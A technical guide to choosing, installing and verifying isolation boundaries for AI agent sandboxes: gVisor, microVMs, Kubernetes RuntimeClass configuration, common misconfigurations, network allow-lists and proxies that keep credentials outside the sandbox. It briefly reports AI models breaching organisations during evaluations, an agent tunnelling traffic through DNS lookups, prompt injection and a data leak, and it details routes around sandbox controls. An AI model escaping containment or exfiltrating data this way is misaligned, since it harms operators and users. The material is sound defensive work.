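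Firecracker has the same limitation, so Docker wrote its own monitor that works on all three systems. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about this. A new monitor has had less outside testing than Firecracker, and running a microVM doesn't show how well Docker has confined the monitor. Docker says that start-up is fast and that there is no trade-off, but it gives no start-up times.

The same post says there is "no path back to the host", but Docker's product documentation, *Isolation layers*, qualifies that claim. A local sandbox usually starts with the agent having write access to the project's directory on the host. The agent could change a build file there that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Docker advises users to review such files as if they came from an untrusted contributor.

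An optional mode gives the AI agent a private copy of the project so that it can't alter the original, but it can still read everything in the directory, including files that contain secrets. By default, the AI agent can also use the user's SSH agent, the program that holds login keys, to authenticate. The promise is therefore reasonable for the kernel boundary, which the AI agent could cross only by exploiting a flaw, but not for the product as a whole.

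### The products compared

| Product | Boundary | Operator's reason | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | gVisor | Not stated in the bug-bounty rules | Inferred from inside by pncnmnp; consistent with OpenAI's rules | June 2026; rules from July 2024 and November 2025 |
| claude.ai | gVisor | Protect servers and separate customers with well-tested software | Stated by Anthropic | May 2026 |
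| GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor | Containers are often insufficient for agents | Stated by Google, gVisor's creator and the seller of GKE | Announced April 2026, according to Forkast |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | gVisor, Kata or the cluster's default | The operator decides | Stated by Agent Sandbox | April 2026 |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | MicroVM for each session | Keep users' sessions apart | Stated by AWS, the seller | Undated documentation |
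| Azure dynamic sessions | Hyper-V for each session | Untrusted code from customers who may be hostile | Stated by Microsoft, the maker of Hyper-V | May 2024; general release November 2024 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | A kernel exploit stays inside the sandbox | Stated by E2B, the seller; researchers saw Firecracker in the self-hosted version | Undated post |
| Docker Sandboxes (local) | MicroVM with Docker's own monitor | Agents need Docker, on three operating systems | Stated by Docker, the seller | April 2026 |
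| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Users can't judge shell commands | Stated by Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Claude Code | Process-level sandbox | The agent needs the developer's files; fewer permission requests | Stated by Anthropic, which published the sandbox's source code | October 2025 and May 2026 |

Modal, Vercel and Cloudflare also sell sandboxes for agents. Their boundaries are not checked here, so the table leaves them out.

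Every organisation in the table that sells isolation recommends the kind it sells, so its comparisons with rival designs deserve more doubt than its descriptions of its own. A company would take a large risk by lying about its own design, because customers can partly check what it says.

Plain containers are still common in training. Amazon trains coding agents in them, and DeepSeek uses both containers and microVMs. A training operator can keep outside customers off its machines, so it has less need for a boundary between tenants.

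### Why Tencent chose gVisor and Bhardwaj advises microVMs

Tencent also runs its sandboxes for training, but it decided against plain containers. Tan and colleagues wanted to keep agents' code away from the host kernel, and they give four reasons for doing it with gVisor:

- It fits the Docker and Kubernetes systems that Tencent already has, so nobody has to build a new system for maintaining guest kernels.
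- It runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, which they say makes it much cheaper than renting whole physical servers for microVMs.
- It starts faster and uses fewer resources.
- It works more easily with graphics processors.

The engineers are responsible for Tencent's internal container systems, which helps explain why they care so much about compatibility with existing tools. They published their account on gVisor's blog, where a more critical one would have been less likely to appear. They give no prices to support their claim about cost, which assumes that microVMs need physical servers. Some clouds no longer require them. But Tencent has no obvious reason to promote gVisor, and its cloud division develops a microVM system, CubeSandbox.

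Bhardwaj gave the opposite advice in his 2026 talk, telling founders to start with microVMs and look at alternatives only if those don't meet their needs. He argued that engineers can usually make a slow system faster, but a company may never win back its customers' trust after a breach. He also expects most teams to need a complete Linux machine eventually.

This is one engineer's advice, not OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT was apparently running on gVisor that same month, when the blogger examined it, and the talk gives no evidence that OpenAI plans to change that. Bhardwaj was on the Google team that developed crosvm, Firecracker's predecessor, so he knows microVMs unusually well but may also think of them before alternatives.

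Tencent and Bhardwaj disagree partly because they have different operators in mind. In a founder's product, one escape could expose many customers' data, while an escape in Tencent's training runs would mainly threaten Tencent's own systems. Tencent can also test its training tasks under gVisor in advance, and it has engineers who can fix gVisor when a task fails. A founder can't predict what users will ask an agent to install and may have nobody who could add a missing feature to the Sentry, so using a real Linux kernel removes a lot of uncertainty.

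Bhardwaj and Tencent also mean different things by "cost". Bhardwaj means slowness, which techniques such as warm pools can hide. Tencent's main complaints are the expense of renting machines and the work of maintaining a second kernel, which clever engineering does less to reduce.

Bhardwaj's point that a breach can't be undone is persuasive, but it only favours microVMs if they make a breach less likely. Suppose that microVMs would cost a company an extra $100,000 a year and that a breach would cost it $20 million. The microVMs are worth the money if they reduce the yearly chance of a breach by more than

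$100{,}000 / 20{,}000{,}000 = 0.5\%$

in absolute terms, for example from 1% to below 0.5%. Compared with plain containers running strangers' code, a reduction of that size is easy to believe. Compared with gVisor, nobody has the data to say. Putting a higher price on lost trust lowers the threshold, but it doesn't settle which of the two boundaries is more likely to fail. Bhardwaj's argument therefore works best against plain containers. His case against gVisor rests more on compatibility, where Tencent's tests found almost no difference after its fixes, though mainly for building and testing software.

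## Choosing, installing and checking a boundary

Before choosing between Tencent's answer and Bhardwaj's, a team has to establish the facts about its own tenants, jobs and machines, since some of them rule out an option before anyone needs to test it. A workable order is:

1. Decide whose data needs protection from whose code. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, separates the boundary between a sandbox and its host from the boundary between the sandbox and every other machine. gVisor and microVMs enforce only the first.
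2. List the software, kernel features and devices that the jobs need, and the longest start-up delay that users will accept.
3. Discard every option that cannot meet the list.
4. Run real jobs under runc and under each remaining candidate, on the same type of machine.
5. Compare the failures and the cost of each finished job.
6. Deploy the chosen boundary to a small share of the work, then extend it.
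7. Verify from outside the sandbox that the intended runtime is in force, and repeat the check after every upgrade.

### Lambda's six criteria

AWS's engineers used six criteria to choose a replacement for Lambda's original containers. They work well as a checklist for agent sandboxes too.

| Criterion | What Lambda required | What to find out about an agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Functions can safely share hardware, without gaining privileges or leaking data | Which flaws would expose whose data |
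| Overhead and density | Thousands of functions on a machine, with little waste | Memory and processor time that the boundary adds to each sandbox |
| Performance | Nearly native speed, whatever the neighbours do | Time per job on a full machine |
| Compatibility | Any Linux program, without changes | Jobs that fail only under the candidate |
| Fast switching | Quick start and clean-up | Delay before the first command at the busiest time |
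| Soft allocation | Functions use only what they need, so a machine can promise more than it has | Resources that idle sandboxes give back |

Agache and colleagues quantified some of these criteria but found that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative". A team should therefore treat isolation as a pass-or-fail requirement, because adding up scores for all six criteria would let an option's low cost make up for a boundary that doesn't protect customers.

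Lambda's engineers initially aimed for an overhead of no more than 10% on memory and processor time, which is a useful test of a managed service. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists a fixed overhead of 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core for each microVM pod. The memory is 25% of a 512 MiB sandbox but only 6% of a 2,048 MiB one, and a sandbox needs at least 1,300 MiB to meet the target. A quarter of a core is 12.5% of a two-core sandbox, slightly over the target. These microVMs use Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor, and their memory overhead is far larger than the few megabytes people quote for a monitor alone.

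### Discarding and testing candidates

A team's hardware and software can rule out some options. A team needs physical servers or nested virtualization to run microVMs on Linux. Jobs that need a graphics processor can't run in Firecracker or GKE's microVMs. A tool that depends on io_uring can rule out gVisor. GKE also doesn't support privileged containers, which have nearly all of root's powers, under gVisor. It can run them in its microVMs, where they get root access only to the guest.

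The remaining candidates need a paired test like Tencent's. The useful result is the number of jobs that fail only under the candidate. If such failures occur at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ jobs picked at random from the team's real workload is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so seeing none in 300 jobs suggests a rate below roughly 1%. At 1%, a service with 70,000 runs a day could still have 700 such failures daily. If the team saw none in 3,000 jobs, the limit would be about 70 a day.

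The team can calculate the cost per job by dividing a machine's hourly price by the number of jobs it finishes in an hour. If a $4 machine finishes 1,000 jobs an hour under runc and 850 under the candidate, the cost rises from 0.40 to 0.47 cents a job. The test should fill the machine with sandboxes before measuring, since production machines run full.

Some problems appear only after deployment. Lambda's Firecracker servers had simultaneous multithreading turned off, unlike its older servers, and the change in timing exposed small bugs in AWS's software development kit and in a widely used web client. The engineers could spot such differences because they recorded delays and errors for each design separately.

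A team replacing plain containers should be more careful than Lambda's engineers were about moving users back to the old system. Lambda's old design still separated customers with virtual machines, but a public service that returned to plain containers would lose its main protection. It should instead return to an earlier version of the new boundary or stop accepting jobs.

### Three cases

The checklist leads to different answers for a coding agent on one developer's laptop, a public code interpreter, and large-scale training rollouts in rented virtual machines.

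| Criterion | Laptop agent | Public interpreter | Training rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Protect the developer's files and keys from the agent | Protect every customer from the others | Protect weights, credentials and grades from rollouts |
| Overhead and density | Hardly matter for one sandbox | Affect the price of every session | Cost little compared with graphics processors |
| Performance | Short commands should feel immediate | Most jobs are short | Builds make many system calls |
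| Compatibility | The developer's own tools and operating system | Packages that nobody can predict | Known tasks that the team can test |
| Fast switching | Dozens of commands a minute | Users wait for each start | One slow start can delay a group |
| Soft allocation | Hardly matters | Many sessions are idle | Rollouts often wait for the model, but many start together |

A laptop has one user, so the sandbox mainly has to protect that user's keys and files. gVisor and Firecracker both need Linux, but about 60% of the coding-agent users Prasakis surveyed used macOS.

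A process-level sandbox is the best choice here. The developer should run the whole agent inside it, let the agent write only to the project's directory, block access to SSH keys and other secrets, and permit only the network addresses the project needs. Prasakis prefers a microVM because he assumes the agent is hostile, but he leaves open whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt, the macOS process sandbox. A project directory shared into a microVM also remains exposed to the agent.

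His survey also gives a practical reason to start with something light. Fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users in it ran their agents in a sandbox, and a strong sandbox won't protect developers who find it too awkward to use. The survey was informal, and he recruited its 68 respondents largely through his own networks, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

The decision reverses if the agent regularly runs code from strangers, for example to test contributions to an open-source project. Such code could realistically attack the laptop through a flaw in its kernel, so a local microVM is worth the extra set-up, provided the developer copies the code into it and doesn't share the home directory with it.

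Customers of a public interpreter can write or upload hostile programs, and the operator cannot know in advance which packages they will install. The best fit is a separate microVM for each session, with a jailed monitor and no nested virtualization inside the guest. The guest's real Linux kernel avoids most compatibility problems, and the jailed monitor gives hostile code a narrow interface to the host.

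Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* also describes microVMs as stronger isolation than gVisor. Google created gVisor and sells both, so it has no obvious reason to understate gVisor's isolation, but it gives no measurements. GKE's microVMs take one to two seconds to start and gVisor takes less than 0.2, so a chat product would need a warm pool of microVMs.

If the operator can rent neither physical servers nor machines with nested virtualization, gVisor is the right choice. Plain containers are not an acceptable substitute for gVisor or a microVM.

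In **training rollouts**, one company owns all the data, but hostile or badly behaved code could still steal model weights or change another rollout's grade. gVisor fits best because it runs in ordinary rented machines, it can use GPUs, and the team can test its tasks before training. The weights should be on separate machines.

Rollouts that need graphics processors should also have their own machines. On GKE, gVisor supports only some graphics processor models, only programs that use CUDA (NVIDIA's software for general calculation), and only the default and latest driver versions for each GKE release. Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxes take turns on one graphics processor, because sharing one this way doesn't fully isolate them from each other. The team should therefore plan for at least one whole graphics processor per sandbox.

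If important tasks fail only under gVisor and the team cannot fix the failures, it should run those tasks in microVMs on rented machines that allow nested virtualization. If such a task also needs a GPU, it should run in a virtual machine with a whole GPU assigned to it.

### Installing the runtime on Kubernetes

On Kubernetes, the operator defines a RuntimeClass, a named setting that tells a machine which container runtime to use. Each workload then requests it by name. The operator first installs runsc on the machines and adds it to containerd's configuration under a handler name, here `runsc`. The RuntimeClass connects a public name to that handler:

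```
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    sandbox: gvisor
```

The last three lines restrict these pods to machines that the operator has labelled `sandbox: gvisor`. Without them, Kubernetes assumes that every machine in the cluster has runsc. A pod then requests the class:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: session-1
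spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: python
    image: python-sandbox
```

The `automountServiceAccountToken` line keeps Kubernetes from placing one of its own access tokens in the sandbox. For Kata, the operator installs Kata's runtime and creates a RuntimeClass for its handler. A RuntimeClass can also declare the boundary's overhead, which Kubernetes then reserves for each pod. If the operator doesn't declare that overhead, Kubernetes may put too many microVMs on one machine.

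GKE does most of this for the customer. The operator creates a group of machines with the option `--sandbox=type=gvisor` or `--sandbox=type=microvm`, adding `--enable-nested-virtualization` for microVMs. GKE labels the machines and keeps ordinary pods off them by default. An operator can still allow ordinary pods there, so a pod on a sandbox machine isn't necessarily in a sandbox.

### Why a sandbox should fail rather than fall back to runc

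According to the Kubernetes documentation, if a pod names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist, or the machine can't run the class's handler, the pod fails and runs nothing. Leaving out the class is more dangerous, because the pod then starts under the default runtime, usually runc. The user's program works normally, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

The harness can create the same problem if its developers, wanting fewer errors, have it retry failed jobs under runc. An attacker then has a reason to make gVisor fail. One flaw from 2024 let root inside a gVisor sandbox crash it. Such a crash is normally only a nuisance, but an automatic retry under runc would run the attacker's code in a plain container. A harness should therefore report the failure or retry only under the same boundary.

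Kubernetes can enforce this when someone creates a pod. Podala Narasimha uses its admission policies, rules that the cluster applies before it accepts a change, to limit what agents can do. The operator can use the same feature to reject any pod in the sandboxes' namespace that doesn't satisfy this rule:

`has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) && object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'`

Here, "namespace" means a named division of the cluster, not the kernel feature. The rule checks only the class's name, so someone who can replace the class could point that name to runc. Kubernetes recommends that only cluster administrators be allowed to change these classes.

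### Confirming which runtime is in force

The simplest check lists the class of every pod:

`kubectl get pods -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,CLASS:.spec.runtimeClassName`

Google Cloud considers this more trustworthy than a command inside the pod, because hostile code could falsify its output. For example, the gVisor boot messages from `dmesg` are convenient for a first test, but the gVisor project warns that an attacker can easily imitate them.

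On GKE, Google maintains the link between the class and the runtime. On a self-managed cluster, the operator also has to check which handler the class specifies and which program containerd runs for that handler. gVisor's *Containerd Quick Start* uses `crictl inspectp` to inspect a pod from the machine it runs on. That machine's process list should also contain a Sentry for each gVisor pod, or a monitor for each microVM.

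Checks from inside are still useful if the operator runs them in a fresh test sandbox that contains no untrusted code. In Google's example, `uname -r` prints `4.19.0-gvisor` in the pod, while the host's kernel is `6.12.94+`. For a GKE microVM, the file `/sys/class/dmi/id/product_name` should contain `cloud-hypervisor`. A microVM's guest kernel can have the same version number as the host's, so matching versions are a reason to investigate further but don't prove that the sandbox is missing.

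The operator should also try to create one pod with no class and another with a class that doesn't exist. With the admission rule in place, Kubernetes should reject both. Running these tests automatically after every cluster upgrade catches mistakes that a single check on launch day would miss.

### Faults that undo either boundary

A sandbox can have the right runtime and still give an attacker what they want. These faults are common enough to check for in every new sandbox configuration:

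| Fault | How it shows | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox shares a host folder | A `hostPath` volume in the pod's description, or a test file from the sandbox that appears on the host | Copy files in and results out |
| The sandbox shares a control socket | A Docker or containerd socket among its files | Remove the socket and run any Docker the agent needs inside the sandbox |
| Host networking | `hostNetwork: true` in the pod's description, `--network=host` in runsc's settings, or the host's addresses inside the sandbox | Turn it off and give the sandbox its own network |
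| Reusable credentials | Keys in files or environment variables, or an access token from Kubernetes or the cloud provider | Remove them and have a proxy outside the sandbox add credentials |
| One sandbox serves several users | Two users with one sandbox identifier in the logs, or a test file that a second user can read | Create a sandbox for each user's session and delete it afterwards |
| Late patches | A kernel, runtime or monitor older than the latest fixed version, or sandboxes that started before the fix | Replace hosts and end old sandboxes on a schedule |

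A shared folder carries the same risk as the project directory in Docker Sandboxes, and an attacker can use it without escaping the sandbox. The restricted Pod Security Standard, a ready-made set of Kubernetes rules, rejects host folders and host networking. According to Google Cloud, storage drivers run outside the sandbox and may have privileged access to the host, so they should have only the permissions they need.

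Giving a sandbox access to Docker's control socket is riskier than giving it access to most folders. Docker normally runs as root, and a program that can reach the socket can start containers on the host with settings it chooses. A separate kernel around the sandbox doesn't restrict containers that Docker starts outside it.

Host networking is easier to miss under gVisor than in a GKE microVM. Under gVisor, the setting may be in runsc's configuration on the machine, which a review of pod descriptions doesn't cover. A GKE microVM with `hostNetwork: true` cannot reach anything outside its pod, so the mistake is obvious at once.

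Changing the boundary can also expose credentials. Cloud machines can contact a metadata service that describes the machine and often supplies access tokens. On GKE, pods on gVisor machines cannot reach the machine's metadata, but pods in microVMs can until the operator adds a network rule to block access. A team that moved from gVisor to microVMs for stronger isolation could expose those tokens without noticing.

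To prevent users from sharing a sandbox, the harness should record the owner when it creates the sandbox and check that record on every request.

Agache and colleagues patch a host by replacing the whole host from a new image, because they found it too difficult to keep a large fleet consistent by updating packages in place. They then check that the fix has reached every host.

If an operator replaces a tenth of the hosts at a time and waits for their sandboxes to finish, replacing them all takes ten rounds. With a 12-hour limit on each sandbox, that is at most 5 days. If agents may run for three days, it can take 30 days, which is too slow for fixing a serious flaw unless the operator can save the agents' work and stop them early.

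### Restricting network traffic

Neither gVisor nor a microVM checks what a program sends or where it sends it, so a permitted connection can carry a stolen file as easily as a package request. The gVisor project also points out that an attacker may not need to escape the sandbox if they can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

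The usual protection is an outbound allow-list, which blocks every destination except those the operator has named. Podala Narasimha gives most code sandboxes no outside access. When a task needs access, he sends the traffic through an inspecting proxy and requires approval. Standard Kubernetes network rules use IP addresses, which outside services often change, so he recommends rules that use host names. These need an additional network component such as Cilium.

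Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a stricter arrangement. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, and its requests travel over a direct channel to a proxy on the host. If a program wants to install a package, the proxy does the following:

1. It looks up the requested host name and refuses private addresses and those of cloud metadata services.
2. It compares the name with the allow-list and asks a separate program, which the agent cannot reach, to approve and record the connection.
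3. It connects to the address it has just checked, so a later change to the name's address has no effect.
4. For an encrypted connection, it confirms that the program is contacting the server it asked for.

A person must also approve requests to unlisted hosts. The microVM never looks up domain names itself, which closes a route that many allow-lists leave open. Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about an agent that reached an outside chatbot by hiding traffic in domain-name lookups. Blocking web traffic doesn't close this kind of channel if the sandbox can still look up any name.

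An allow-list cannot control what an approved server does with the data it receives. Ghosh notes that some approved services fetch pages for their callers and could pass information on. In the Claude Cowork leak, data went to an attacker's account on an approved service. Where possible, the proxy should check the account as well as the host, and a package mirror should refuse uploads.

In Ghosh's own tests, his first version passed all 13 end-to-end checks, and random-input tests found nine faults, which he fixed. These results are good evidence that the design works as described, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. This version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, so its network controls are stronger than its confinement of the monitor.

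Jobs that need no network access are safest with an empty list of allowed destinations. Podala Narasimha describes the most dangerous combination as untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside. An agent that analyses a customer's spreadsheet may need the first two, but it can usually work without outside communication if the operator installs common packages beforehand.

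### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Many agents need a key to use an online service. If the operator puts the key in an environment variable, any program in the sandbox can read it and send it wherever the network rules permit. An attacker who obtains the key can still use it after the operator deletes the sandbox.

In Ghosh's design, the real key stays on the host and the microVM receives a meaningless placeholder. When the agent sends a request, the proxy checks that it is going to the service the operator issued the key for, then replaces the placeholder with the real key in one particular header. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the real key from replies, in case the service repeats it.

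The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement, so the sandbox must trust a certificate from the proxy. Some programs will refuse the connection. The paired test should include these programs, so that nobody fixes the problem later by putting the real key back in the sandbox.

The agent can still use a key it cannot read. If the key allows deleting every repository in a company, a prompt injection can make the agent request that deletion, and the proxy will add the key as usual. The key therefore needs narrow permissions and should expire soon. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's login for a temporary token that identifies both the user and the agent, and allowing only actions that both have permission to take. An agent that has to fix one project might get permission to propose changes to it for an hour, and a person would approve the changes before they take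 effect.
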